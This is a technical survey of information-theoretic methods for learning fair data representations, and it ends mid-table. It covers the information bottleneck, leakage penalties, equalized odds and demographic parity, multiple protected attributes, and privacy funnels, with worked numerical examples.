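# Information-theoretic fair representations: learning features that predict outcomes while hiding protected attributes

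## The problem: features that predict an outcome without revealing group membership

A fair representation is a recoded version of data about people that keeps what helps to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and removes what would reveal a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Anyone who receives the recoded data can train an ordinary prediction model on it, and if the recoding has worked, the model has no group information to use. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced the idea to machine learning in *Learning Fair Representations*. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) found in *10 Years of Fair Representations* that the field's basic concepts and objectives had not changed.

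The input X is the recorded data about a person, the target Y is the outcome to predict, and the protected attribute S is the group membership to hide. An encoder is a rule that turns X into the representation Z, the recoded data that someone releases or passes on. In the information-theoretic approach, researchers measure both prediction and concealment with the same quantity, mutual information, and then look for the encoder that gives the best trade-off between them.

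### Why deleting the column fails

Dropping the protected attribute S from the data does not necessarily hide it, because the remaining features can still predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of these redundant encodings. The classic case is redlining, where a lender uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or class. US ZIP codes correlate with ethnicity, so a file that includes them can reveal ethnicity even without an ethnicity column.

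Deleting the postcode as well is not enough to hide a person's group, because many weak clues add up. Suppose a file holds many independent numerical features, each following a normal curve, and the averages of two equally large groups differ on each feature by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess of a person's group from one such feature is right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 100 features it is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 about 98%. No single feature reveals much about group membership, so there is no natural place to stop deleting, and deleting all 400 would also remove any information they carry about repayment.

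This can happen without anyone intending it. If group membership helps to predict the outcome in the historical data, training for accuracy rewards any combination of features that approximates group membership. Zemel and colleagues note that systems trained on past decisions inherit past biases in this way. Deleting S also prevents an organisation from measuring how well the remaining columns predict it.

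### A trusted party between the data and the decision

Someone therefore has to hold S to remove its traces. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) split the work between a trusted data owner and a vendor who need not be trusted. Their example came from a newspaper report on an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to decide which card to show. The owner does the sorting, under a rule that similar people must receive similar probabilities of each result. The vendor's preferences enter only through a loss function, a table of how undesirable each assignment would be to the vendor. The scheme needs a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, and Dwork and colleagues admit that finding one is among the hardest parts.

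Zemel and colleagues moved the dividing line. In their version an impartial party builds a map from people to representations, and vendors are free to turn those representations into decisions however they like. The map comes from training data and extends to people outside it, which the earlier scheme did not provide for. Each person lands, with some probability, on one of K prototypes, and the central requirement is that both groups land on every prototype equally often:

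P(Z = k | S = 1) = P(Z = k | S = 0) for every k.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties: the gap between the two sides of that equation, the error in rebuilding X from the prototypes, and the error in predicting Y. Zemel and colleagues point out that when the gap is small on new data as well as on the training sample, the mutual information between Z and S is also small. Their paper therefore already has the information-theoretic aim, although its penalty is a simple difference between probabilities.

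McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, name three parties to the arrangement. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, cleans the data. A data user, such as a bank, trains a model on the result, and a regulator oversees fair use. The producer need not know Y, which is realistic when the outcomes are the bank's own loan records. They separate the roles because a bank wants accurate predictions and may favour accuracy over fairness. It may even have reason to test the cleaned data with a deliberately weak model, to make the data look cleaner than they are. Keeping S from the bank reduces accuracy compared with a single trusted organisation that sees everything, and McNamara and colleagues call this loss the "cost of mistrust". Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, start from a similar worry,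 that third parties with unknown objectives will use whatever representation they receive.

Learning a representation Z may often not be worthwhile. Hardt and colleagues show how to set a different cut-off for each group on a finished score, sometimes with a little randomness, so that the decisions meet a chosen fairness standard. Cerrato and colleagues observe that such corrections are provably optimal when the law and the setting allow S to be used at the moment of decision, and that neural representations are hard to interpret. In their view, the separation of roles is the only advantage unique to fair representations. That seems right, so the case for the approach is strongest when the party trusted with S must release data to others. It also depends on the released data hiding S as well as its maker believes, which only testing can establish.

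### Measuring what the data reveal

In a simple example, a population has four equally common types of person, and X records only a person's type. The outcome might be finishing a difficult training course. This example simplifies the distribution that Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) use to test an algorithm in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*.

| Type (X) | Group (S) | Chance that Y = 1 |
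|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.4 |
| 2 | A | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | 0.3 |
| 4 | B | 0.1 |

In the original example, S has four values. Two occur only with types 1 and 2, and the other two occur only with types 3 and 4. Merging each pair gives groups A and B. This does not change any information value below, because the two values in each pair have the same distribution over the types.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable A it is

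H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

in bits. A yes-or-no variable with probability p of "yes" has entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the answer is certain. The groups are equally large, so H(S) = 1 bit. A quarter of the whole population has Y = 1, so H(Y) = h(0.25) = 0.8113 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which Zhong and colleagues use; one bit is about 0.693 nats.)

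The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, after one learns B. Mutual information is the difference:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the equivalent form H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), where H(A,B) is the entropy of the pair. This form shows that mutual information is symmetric in A and B. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It suits the problem because a value of zero rules out every kind of dependence, including those that a correlation coefficient can miss.

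The type X determines the group S, because types 1 and 2 are always in group A and types 3 and 4 are always in group B. H(S|X) is therefore 0, and I(X;S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the largest value possible here. Releasing X fully reveals the group even though X contains no group column.

What X carries about the outcome is far less. Averaging h(0.4), h(0.2), h(0.3) and h(0.1) gives H(Y|X) = 0.7608 bits, so

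I(X;Y) = 0.8113 − 0.7608 = 0.0505 bits.

The figure is small because knowing a person's type still leaves quite a lot of uncertainty about what they will do. Releasing X in this population reveals about twenty times as much information about the group as about the outcome.

Part of the 0.0505 bits is itself group information. The outcome rate is 0.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B, and averaging h(0.3) and h(0.2) gives H(Y|S) = 0.8016 bits. Hence I(S;Y) = 0.8113 − 0.8016 = 0.0097 bits. To find the rest one needs conditional mutual information, the information B gives about A once C is already known:

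I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C).

Here I(X;Y|S) = 0.8016 − 0.7608 = 0.0408 bits. Because the type determines the group, I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y|S) = 0.0097 + 0.0408 = 0.0505 bits. About a fifth of the predictive information in X is therefore information about group membership. The other four fifths distinguishes people within the same group, which is encouraging, but we need a further calculation to find how much of it an encoder can keep while hiding the group.

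### What no later model can recover

An encoder is a conditional distribution P(Z|X). It may be deterministic, so that Z is a function of X, or it may be random. The tutorial *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) treats it as a random map. Randomness can help hide group membership, because if types from both groups sometimes produce the same value of Z, that value no longer determines the group.

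The standard assumption about encoders is the Markov condition, which Zhong and colleagues write as a chain:

(Y,S) → X → Z.

This condition means that once X is fixed, Z has no further dependence on S or Y. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) gives the practical reason that whoever encodes a new person's data has no direct access to that person's group or outcome. The trusted party still needs to know how S relates to X to design the encoder, but does not consult S when running it. The condition allows S to be one of the columns of X, as McNamara and colleagues note. The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues satisfies the condition only if X includes S, because the method weights the input features differently for the two groups.

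The condition has a consequence on which the whole approach rests, the data-processing inequality. One can expand the information that X and Z jointly give about S in two ways:

I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z).

Under the Markov condition the second term on the left is zero, so

I(S;Z) = I(S;X) − I(S;X|Z) ≤ I(S;X).

The term I(S;X|Z) is the group information that the encoder removed, and the two sides are equal only when it removed none. The group information that remains, I(Z;S), is the leakage. Xie's lecture notes for an information theory course at Duke University state the general principle as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference," and it also applies to predictions. When a data user computes a prediction Ŷ from Z alone, the chain becomes S → X → Z → Ŷ, so I(Ŷ;S) cannot exceed I(Z;S).

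The inequality gives a stronger assurance than a failed attempt to guess S from Z, because it holds for every model, however large, including one trained solely to recover S. McNamara and colleagues criticise earlier methods on this point, since a regulator can learn little about the next model from the fact that one model did not discriminate. The inequality assumes that Z is all the user knows about the person. A bank that matches Z to its own customer files, which contain addresses, violates this assumption and can learn about S from the files.

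The inequality also means that I(Z;Y) can never exceed I(X;Y), so an encoder can lose predictive information but cannot add any. An encoder that ignores X and outputs a coin flip hides S completely, but its Z is useless for predicting Y. It is harder to remove the information about S while keeping the information about Y when the same columns of X contain both.

### Two standards for a fair decision

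Leakage is a property of data, while discrimination law and ordinary complaints concern decisions. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires that the decision be independent of the group. For a yes-or-no decision this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B),

or I(Ŷ;S) = 0. By the data-processing inequality, a representation with zero leakage guarantees parity for every decision that anyone makes from it.

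Suppose a college in the example offers places to everyone whose type has at least a 0.3 chance of finishing the course. This rule admits types 1 and 3, which make up half of each group, so parity holds. But among people who would finish, it admits a smaller share of group A, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) or 67%, than of group B, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) or 75%.

Equalized odds, the standard that Hardt and colleagues propose, forbids this. It requires the decision to be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome, I(Ŷ;S|Y) = 0, so that both groups have the same rates of correct and mistaken acceptances. A college that predicted every outcome perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but violate parity, because it would admit 30% of group A and 20% of group B.

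Hardt and colleagues consider that second case a serious flaw in demographic parity, since it rules out the ideal predictor whenever outcome rates differ between groups. They add that parity lets a firm choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. The objection is strong, but it assumes that the recorded Y can be trusted. McNamara and colleagues report the reply that when biased decisions produced the recorded outcomes, a standard that ignores those outcomes may be more suitable. The choice therefore depends on where Y came from, since a past manager's hiring decisions may be less trustworthy than repayment records. A designer who trusts the outcomes can require equalized odds in the representation itself, as *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) does. The goal is then to drive I(Z;S|Y) to zero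 instead of I(Z;S), and every decision made from Z satisfies equalized odds by the same inequality.

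## Writing the objective when the task is known

Once the outcome Y is settled, the designer has to write a single objective to minimise over encoders. The designer must decide which information in Z to reward and which to penalise, whether to keep Z small as well, and whether to express each requirement as a weighted term in the objective or as a fixed limit. These choices matter because two objectives that look nearly alike can favour very different encoders.

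Fairness objectives grew out of the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000 as a way to compress data while keeping what bears on an outcome. The bottleneck method looks for the encoder P(Z|X) that minimises

I(Z;X) − λ I(Z;Y).

The first term measures how much information Z retains about the input, so reducing it compresses the data. The weight λ sets how many bits of compression the designer will give up for one bit of information about the outcome Y. At λ = 0 the best encoder outputs a constant, and as λ grows, Z keeps more of the information that predicts Y.

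The table shows what this leaves out by comparing four encoders on the college example from the previous section. All values are in bits. The "pairing" encoder outputs "high" for types 1 and 3, the stronger type in each group, and "low" for types 2 and 4.

| Encoder | Size, I(Z;X) | Leakage, I(Z;S) | About Y, I(Z;Y) | About Y, given S | About S, given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
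| Group only | 1 | 1 | 0.0097 | 0 | 0.9903 |
| Pairing | 1 | 0 | 0.0393 | 0.0408 | 0.0015 |
| Full type | 2 | 1 | 0.0505 | 0.0408 | 0.9903 |

Releasing the full type instead of the pairing adds 0.0112 bits of information about the outcome and makes the representation one bit larger. The bottleneck objective favors this trade when λ exceeds about 90. The extra bit is the person's group, but the objective does not include S, so it penalizes this bit the same as any other.

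### Adding a penalty for the group

In 2002, eleven years before Zemel and colleagues introduced fair representations, Chechik and Tishby, in *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*, added the missing term. Their bottleneck with side information minimises

I(Z;X) + γ I(Z;S) − λ I(Z;Y),

where γ is the price of a bit about S. (Their own formula places the weight on S inside a bracket multiplied by λ, so their γ is this one divided by λ.) Setting γ to zero gives back the plain bottleneck.

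Their S was any structure in the data that obscures the one a researcher wants to find, and they did not have fairness in mind. For instance, documents can be grouped by subject or by writing style, and a search for genes that mark a disease may turn up patterns that healthy tissue shares. In one test, they sorted newsgroup posts about IBM-compatible hardware from posts about Mac hardware. Using posts from four science newsgroups to define the irrelevant structure raised average accuracy from about 55% with the plain bottleneck to about 63%.

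If S stands for sex or race, this is already the fairness objective. Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022) report in *FUNCK* that later researchers proposed a deep-learning version of the same objective, apparently without knowing of the original. They also find the objective equivalent to the weighted form of the model in *Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022), which trades off complexity, leakage and utility.

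Razeghi and colleagues interpret the leakage term using an adversary who assigns a probability to each possible value of S and receives a penalty of −log of the probability assigned to the true one. The adversary's lowest average penalty is H(S) before seeing Z and H(S|Z) after. The difference is I(Z;S), so γ sets how heavily the objective penalizes the adversary's improvement from seeing Z.

In the college example, the full type beats the pairing above λ ≈ 90 without the penalty. The penalty raises this threshold to λ ≈ 90(1 + γ), or about 985 when γ = 10. A higher γ raises the threshold further, but for any fixed γ a large enough λ still results in disclosure.

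Whether to keep the compression term I(Z;X) is a separate decision. Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, include it to prevent overfitting, since an encoder that retains less of X is less able to fit noise in a finite sample. Zemel and colleagues controlled the same risk by limiting the number of prototypes. Compression also limits leakage, because I(Z;S) can never exceed I(Z;X), but the bound is loose. In the table, the pairing and the group label each take one bit, yet only the group label leaks. The case for a strong compression term is fairly weak if the sample is very large or if recipients may want the data for something besides Y.

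### A weight or a limit

The alternative to prices is a set of fixed limits. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, maximise I(Z;Y) subject to

I(Z;S) ≤ ε and I(Z;X) ≤ r.

They allow some leakage because requiring zero leakage can leave no utility. Their encoder can use S and Y as well as X, which gives it more freedom than the Markov condition allows. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) also has the user choose the limits, and the user can turn off a limit by setting it to infinity.

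A limit is easier to explain and to regulate than a weight. "No more than 0.01 bits about sex" means the same thing for any dataset, while λ = 985 means nothing until someone works out how much information about sex it leaves in the representation. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) strengthens the case for limits by proving that a limit on I(Z;S) also limits the demographic-parity gap of every classifier that uses Z. A weight is easier to optimise, because ordinary training methods minimise a single sum. Many papers therefore state the problem with limits and then solve the weighted version.

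The two versions do not always have the same solutions. Take the extreme case in which X, S and Y are all the same fair bit. The side-information objective reduces to

(1 + γ − λ) I(Z;S).

The best encoder reveals nothing if λ is below 1 + γ and everything if λ is above it. At exactly 1 + γ, all encoders score equally. A designer can trade a tenth of a bit of leakage for a tenth of a bit of prediction by setting the limit I(Z;S) ≤ 0.1, but no weight makes that compromise the only optimum. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, warn about this mismatch in their own method. They suggest rewarding an increasing concave function of the information kept, so that each further bit adds less to the objective. This can make an intermediate target reachable with some weight.

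### Rewarding only what the group does not supply

The objectives so far reward all information about Y, including the part that is merely group membership, and then charge for S separately. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues removed that part from the reward. Their conditional fairness bottleneck asks for

the smallest I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S,Y), subject to I(Z;Y|S) ≥ r.

The quantity in the limit is what Z says about the outcome to someone who already knows the group. The first cost is leakage. The second is leftover detail, meaning whatever Z reveals about X beyond what S and Y together would reveal. Turning the limit into a weighted reward gives

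I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S,Y) − λ I(Z;Y|S).

This has three terms, two of them conditional, but it simplifies to two. The derivation counts the information that Z carries about X, S and Y together in two different orders. The chain rule for mutual information permits any order, provided each new variable is conditioned on those before it. Taking S first, then Y, then X:

I(Z;X,S,Y) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) + I(Z;X|S,Y).

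Taking X first:

I(Z;X,S,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;S,Y|X) = I(Z;X).

The last term vanishes under the Markov condition. Equating the two lines and moving one term across gives

I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S,Y) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|S).

Subtracting λ I(Z;Y|S) from both sides yields the working form:

I(Z;X) − (λ + 1) I(Z;Y|S).

The step that removes I(Z;S,Y|X) needs the joint Markov chain (S,Y)–X–Z. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state two separate chains, S–X–Z and Y–X–Z, which is slightly too weak. Suppose X is constant, S and Y are independent fair bits, and Z is 1 exactly when S and Y differ. Both chains hold, but I(Z;S,Y|X) is one bit. No encoder that takes only X as input could produce this Z, so their result still holds for the encoders they intend.

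The leakage term I(Z;S) no longer appears in the working form, but I(Z;X) still penalizes leakage. Any group information in Z increases I(Z;X) without increasing the reward, I(Z;Y|S), because that term already conditions on S. In Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' interpretation, training the encoder to compress X for a decoder that also receives S discourages encoding S in Z.

This works well in the college example. The pairing and the full type both keep 0.0408 bits about the outcome given the group, but the full type is one bit larger. The pairing therefore scores better at every λ, whereas a large λ reversed the order under the side-information objective.

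The simplification has a price, which is that λ now governs hiding and compression together. A bit of group membership and a bit of harmless leftover detail cost the same, and a designer who lowers λ to hide the group more thoroughly also discards more of everything else. In the table, the pairing beats the constant only when λ + 1 exceeds about 24.5. Below that, the constant has the best score of the four, even though the pairing leaks nothing and is useful. Giving leakage its own weight γ separates the two aims again:

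γ I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S,Y) − λ I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;X) + (γ − 1) I(Z;S) − (λ + 1) I(Z;Y|S).

At γ = 1 the middle term vanishes and the objective is again the conditional fairness bottleneck. Razeghi and colleagues' model keeps size, leakage and utility as separate terms, which seems better when the designer doesn't particularly want to compress. But it adds a second weight to tune and, unlike the simplified form, requires estimating the leakage term during training.

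Researchers still use the conditional version. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) applies it to graphs. The method builds one representation from several views of the same graph and adds a penalty for leftover detail for each view.

### Two cases that separate the rewards

The choice between I(Z;Y) and I(Z;Y|S) as the reward is easiest to judge on extreme cases.

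In the first case, X is only the group label, and outcome rates differ between the groups. An encoder can therefore gain information about Y only by revealing S. The reward I(Z;Y) encourages this leakage, and only the penalty discourages it. With the college's figures, releasing the group label beats releasing nothing once λ exceeds about 103(1 + γ). The conditional reward I(Z;Y|S) is zero for every encoder, because S determines X. The conditional fairness bottleneck then reduces to I(Z;X), and the best encoder is a constant. In the version with a limit, no encoder reaches any r above zero. These results are correct because this X contains no information about the outcome beyond the group label.

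In the second case, I(Z;Y|S) is larger than I(Z;Y). Let S and W be independent fair bits, and let Y be S xor W, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. The input X is W, and the encoder releases it unchanged, so Z = W. Leakage is zero because W is independent of S. Someone who sees only Z can predict Y no better than chance, because S is equally likely to match W or differ from it, whichever value W has. So I(Z;Y) = 0. Someone who also knows S can work out Y exactly, so I(Z;Y|S) = 1 bit. The conditional reward is therefore at its maximum, even though Z is useless for predicting Y to anyone who does not know the group.

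An identity that Gronowski, Paul and colleagues (2022) use in *Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures* explains both cases. The chain rule lets one count what Z says about Y and S together in either order, so

I(Z;Y) + I(Z;S|Y) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S),

and therefore

I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;Y) − I(Z;S) + I(Z;S|Y).

The conditional reward equals the ordinary one, minus the leakage, plus the information Z gives about the group to someone who knows the outcome. In the first case, if Z is the group label, the one bit of leakage cancels the other two terms. In the second, the whole reward comes from the last term, because a person who knows both Y and W can recover S.

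Equalized odds requires that last term to be zero. Between two encoders with the same leakage and the same I(Z;Y), the conditional fairness bottleneck therefore favours the one that violates equalized odds more. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues acknowledge that minimising their objective promotes demographic parity but does not guarantee equalized odds.

How much this matters depends on whether features predict the outcome differently in different groups. In the xor example, the extreme case, the same value of W predicts success in one group and failure in the other. For the college's pairing encoder, I(Z;Y|S) is 0.0408 bits and I(Z;Y) is 0.0393 bits, so only about 4% of the conditional reward is unavailable to a recipient who does not know the group. Since the strongest reason for a fair representation is that the recipient should not know S, it seems unwise to judge one by I(Z;Y|S) alone.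 Reporting I(Z;Y) as well would reveal an xor-like failure.

The rewards also require different data. Under the Markov condition, I(Z;Y) depends on how X relates to Y, and I(Z;S) on how X relates to S. A designer can therefore estimate them from separate tables, one recording outcomes and the other group membership, as long as both describe the same population. Chechik and Tishby worked from two such tables. Estimating I(Z;Y|S) generally requires X, S and Y for the same people, which a bank does not have if it is not allowed to record its borrowers' race.

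### Penalising group information among people with the same outcome

To aim for equalized odds instead of demographic parity, a designer changes the penalty. Ghassami and colleagues choose the encoder that maximises I(Z;Y) subject to

I(Z;S|Y) ≤ C and I(Z;X) ≤ D.

They then minimise the weighted form

α I(Z;X) + β I(Z;S|Y) − I(Z;Y),

with α as the price of size and β as the price of unfairness. They note that it resembles the objective of Chechik and Tishby. The difference is that Z may now reveal the group to the extent that the outcome itself reveals it. If S and Y were the same bit, releasing that bit would incur no fairness penalty at all. In the xor case, by contrast, Z = W earns nothing and pays for a full bit, so this objective avoids the mistake that the conditional reward makes.

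Ghassami and colleagues assume that, given X, the group S provides no further information about the outcome Y. They call this assumption essential because otherwise S would be a direct cause of the label, and using it would not count as discrimination. That argument is hard to accept, since S may still predict Y given X because X omits a relevant feature, or because a biased manager used S to decide the recorded outcomes. A fairness method should guard against the second possibility. The objective still makes sense without the assumption, provided the designer has data that records X, S and Y together.

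The price β has to be separate from the price of compression, or the fairness penalty can vanish. Suppose a designer copies the structure of the conditional fairness bottleneck, replaces I(Z;S) with I(Z;S|Y), and rewards I(Z;Y):

I(Z;S|Y) + I(Z;X|S,Y) − λ I(Z;Y).

Applying the chain rule with Y first shows that the two costs add up to I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). The objective is therefore

I(Z;X) − (λ + 1) I(Z;Y),

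which is the plain information bottleneck, with no S in it. Gronowski and colleagues start from these terms but add a second reward, and their objective simplifies to

I(Z;X) − β₁ I(Z;Y) − β₂ I(Z;Y|S).

They expect a larger β₁ to favour equalized odds and a larger β₂ to favour demographic parity. The first expectation makes some sense, because an encoder that keeps only information relevant to Y reveals little about S once Y is fixed. But the fairness then comes from compression, and the β₁ term does not specifically remove group information.

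*An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025), mentioned in the previous section, imposes I(Z;S|Y) = 0 as a hard limit, but also assumes that S and X are related only through Y. Under that assumption I(X;S|Y) is zero, so by the data-processing inequality I(Z;S|Y) is also zero for every encoder that takes only X as input. The fairness limit therefore excludes none of these encoders. The problem is difficult because of two other limits, one on size and one on how far any single value of Z may shift the probabilities of S.

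Even a real conditional penalty can be misleadingly small. For the college's pairing encoder, I(Z;S|Y) is only 0.0015 bits, yet admitting everyone marked "high" failed equalized odds in the previous section, with admission rates of 67% and 75%. The penalty is small partly because I(Z;S|Y) averages over outcomes. The dependence is 0.0058 bits among people who would finish, but they are only a quarter of the population, and it is close to zero among the rest. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) give each outcome its own weight in their equalized-odds penalty, so a designer can stop a common outcome from outweighing a rare one. Their penalty and the one in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026; "separation" is another name for equalized odds) are both computed from a model's predictions instead of from Z, so they cover only the model being trained.

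### Several attributes at once

Law and policy usually protect several attributes. Chechik and Tishby's extension to several irrelevant variables penalizes each one with a separate term γᵢ I(Z;Sᵢ), but these terms can all be zero while Z still reveals a combination of the attributes.

*INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with job offers to men and women from two imaginary races, orange and green. Men and women receive offers at the same rate, and so do the two races, but green men and orange women receive offers less often than orange men and green women. In the most extreme version, the four combinations are equally common and offers go to all orange men, all green women and nobody else. Half of each sex and half of each race receive an offer, so the decision has zero mutual information with sex alone or race alone, but one bit with the two together.

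The remedy is to treat the attributes as a single vector, S = (S₁, S₂), and penalise I(Z;S₁,S₂). The chain rule shows what this adds:

I(Z;S₁,S₂) = I(Z;S₁) + I(Z;S₂|S₁).

Separate penalties use I(Z;S₂) where the joint penalty uses I(Z;S₂|S₁). In the job example, the first is zero and the second is one bit. The joint penalty is the sum of I(Z;S₁) and I(Z;S₂|S₁), and neither term can be negative, so driving the joint penalty to zero also drives I(Z;S₁) to zero. Reversing the order of the attributes gives the same result for S₂. Kang and colleagues prove more generally that predictions satisfying parity for the full vector of attributes also satisfy it for every subset, so an organisation that later has to report on sex alone need not retrain. Replacing S with the full vector works in every objective above, including the one for equalized odds, because none of them requires S to be binary.

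The joint penalty needs more data because it divides people into many subgroups, some of which will be very small. Three yes-or-no attributes make eight subgroups, and ten make 1,024. Monnier and colleagues estimate the penalty by counting within each small batch of training examples, which works only if the batch includes enough people from every subgroup. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs they use, one combination of sex and body type has hundreds of times as many pictures as another.

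Small groups also contribute little to the penalty. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the population, a representation that only flags its members leaks h(0.01), or about 0.08 bits. A single limit of 0.1 bits for the whole vector would allow that encoder, although it identifies every member of the subgroup with certainty.

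## When the future use is unknown: the link to private data release

Every objective in the previous section requires an outcome Y, but a data holder often has to publish before anyone has chosen one. A credit bureau, for example, may not know which loans its clients will want to assess. It then needs a Z that is useful in general and reveals little about S. Privacy researchers had already studied this problem, with S standing for any secret that the data might reveal. Razeghi and colleagues trace their work back to papers by Reed in 1973 and Yamamoto in 1983.

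### From distortion to the privacy funnel

Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, describe a user, Alice, who sends data to an analyst, Bob, in return for a service such as recommendations. Bob provides the service honestly but also uses the data to infer S. Alice therefore distorts her data X before sending it, drawing the released version Z from a "privacy preserving mapping" P(Z|X), which is equivalent to an encoder. They assume that Bob has unlimited computing power and knows both the mapping and the joint distribution of X and S.

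Bob's belief about S is a probability for each possible value, and a cost function measures how badly the belief fits the truth. Let c₀ be his lowest expected cost before he sees anything, and c(z) his lowest expected cost after he sees Z = z. The threat to Alice is his average saving,

c₀ − E[c(Z)].

Alice minimises this saving subject to E[d(X,Z)] ≤ D, where the distortion measure d scores how far a released value lies from the original. Under the logarithmic cost from the previous section, the saving equals I(Z;S).

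Someone still has to choose d, which is hard when nobody knows what the data are for. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, removed the choice by using the logarithmic cost for usefulness as well. The distortion becomes −log P(x|z), and its average is H(X|Z). Requiring H(X|Z) ≤ D is the same as requiring I(Z;X) ≥ H(X) − D. With r for the right-hand side, this is the privacy funnel:

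the smallest I(Z;S), subject to I(Z;X) ≥ r.

*Privacy for Fairness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2024) states a problem that includes both the funnel and the information bottleneck as special cases: minimise I(Z;S) subject to I(Z;Y) ≥ r. Setting Y = X gives the funnel, and setting S = X gives the bottleneck. The funnel is harder to solve than Calmon and Fawaz's version, which is convex because its distortion limit is linear in the encoder. The funnel is not convex, so an algorithm may stop at a suboptimal encoder.

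A real recipient may care about some other cost than the logarithmic one. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that for any cost between −L and L, the saving is at most

2√2 · L · √I(Z;S),

with the leakage in nats. Zero leakage therefore rules out any saving under any such cost. Small leakage is less reassuring, because of the square root. With L = 1 and a leakage of 0.01 nats, the bound still allows a saving of 0.28.

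The college example shows what the holder gives up by leaving out Y. At r = 1 bit, the pairing encoder solves the funnel because it keeps one bit about the type and leaks nothing. A "crossing" encoder that groups types 1 and 4 together and types 2 and 3 together solves it equally well. But both of the crossing encoder's values have a completion rate of exactly 25%, so I(Z;Y) = 0. Someone who later wants to predict completion gets 0.0393 bits from the pairing encoder and none from the crossing encoder.

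### How the objectives convert into one another

One identity connects the funnels and bottlenecks. The chain rule gives I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S), and the Markov condition makes I(Z;S|X) zero, so

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S).

In other words, the size of Z is the sum of its group information, I(Z;S), and its detail within groups, I(Z;X|S).

The weighted form of the funnel is I(Z;S) − α I(Z;X). Splitting I(Z;X) into its two parts turns this into

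(1 − α) I(Z;S) − α I(Z;X|S).

The reward for keeping X includes a reward for keeping the group, so the net penalty on leakage is only 1 − α. At α = 1 the penalty is zero, and releasing the full type scores the same as releasing the pairing. When α is above 1, the objective rewards leakage.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid this by rewarding only the detail within groups. Their conditional privacy funnel asks for the smallest I(Z;S) subject to I(Z;X|S) ≥ r, and its weighted form is I(Z;S) − λ I(Z;X|S). Substituting I(Z;X) − I(Z;S) for the last term gives

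(1 + λ) I(Z;S) − λ I(Z;X) = (1 + λ) [I(Z;S) − λ/(1 + λ) · I(Z;X)].

The factor 1 + λ does not affect which encoder is best, so this is the ordinary funnel with α = λ/(1 + λ), which is always below 1. The conditional version therefore yields no new encoders, but it excludes the weights at which leakage is not penalized.

The two funnels differ when they use limits instead of weights. In the college example, the detail within groups is at most one bit, so an ordinary funnel with r = 1.5 must leak at least half a bit about the group. The conditional funnel never has to leak anything here, but it has no solution for r above 1. Requiring general detail can therefore bring in group information, which helps explain why funnels have leaked more in experiments than objectives written for a known task.

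A holder may know one use of the data and expect others. For this case Machado de Freitas and Geiger propose the conditional privacy funnel with side information, which minimises

I(Z;S) − λ I(Z;X|S) − μ I(Z;Y|S).

If the holder has recorded outcomes for only some people, training can set μ to zero for the rest. Setting μ to zero for everyone recovers the conditional funnel. The conditional fairness bottleneck also becomes the conditional funnel if Y = X, because its penalty on leftover detail, I(Z;X|S,Y), is then zero.

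The table splits I(Z;X) into its two parts in every objective so that the weights can be compared. The last row is Chechik and Tishby's objective from the previous section.

| Objective | Group information | Detail within groups | Information about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy funnel | penalty 1 − α | reward α | no weight |
| Conditional privacy funnel | penalty 1 | reward λ | no weight |
| Funnel with side information | penalty 1 | reward λ | reward μ, given S |
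| Conditional fairness bottleneck | penalty 1 | penalty 1 | reward λ + 1, given S |
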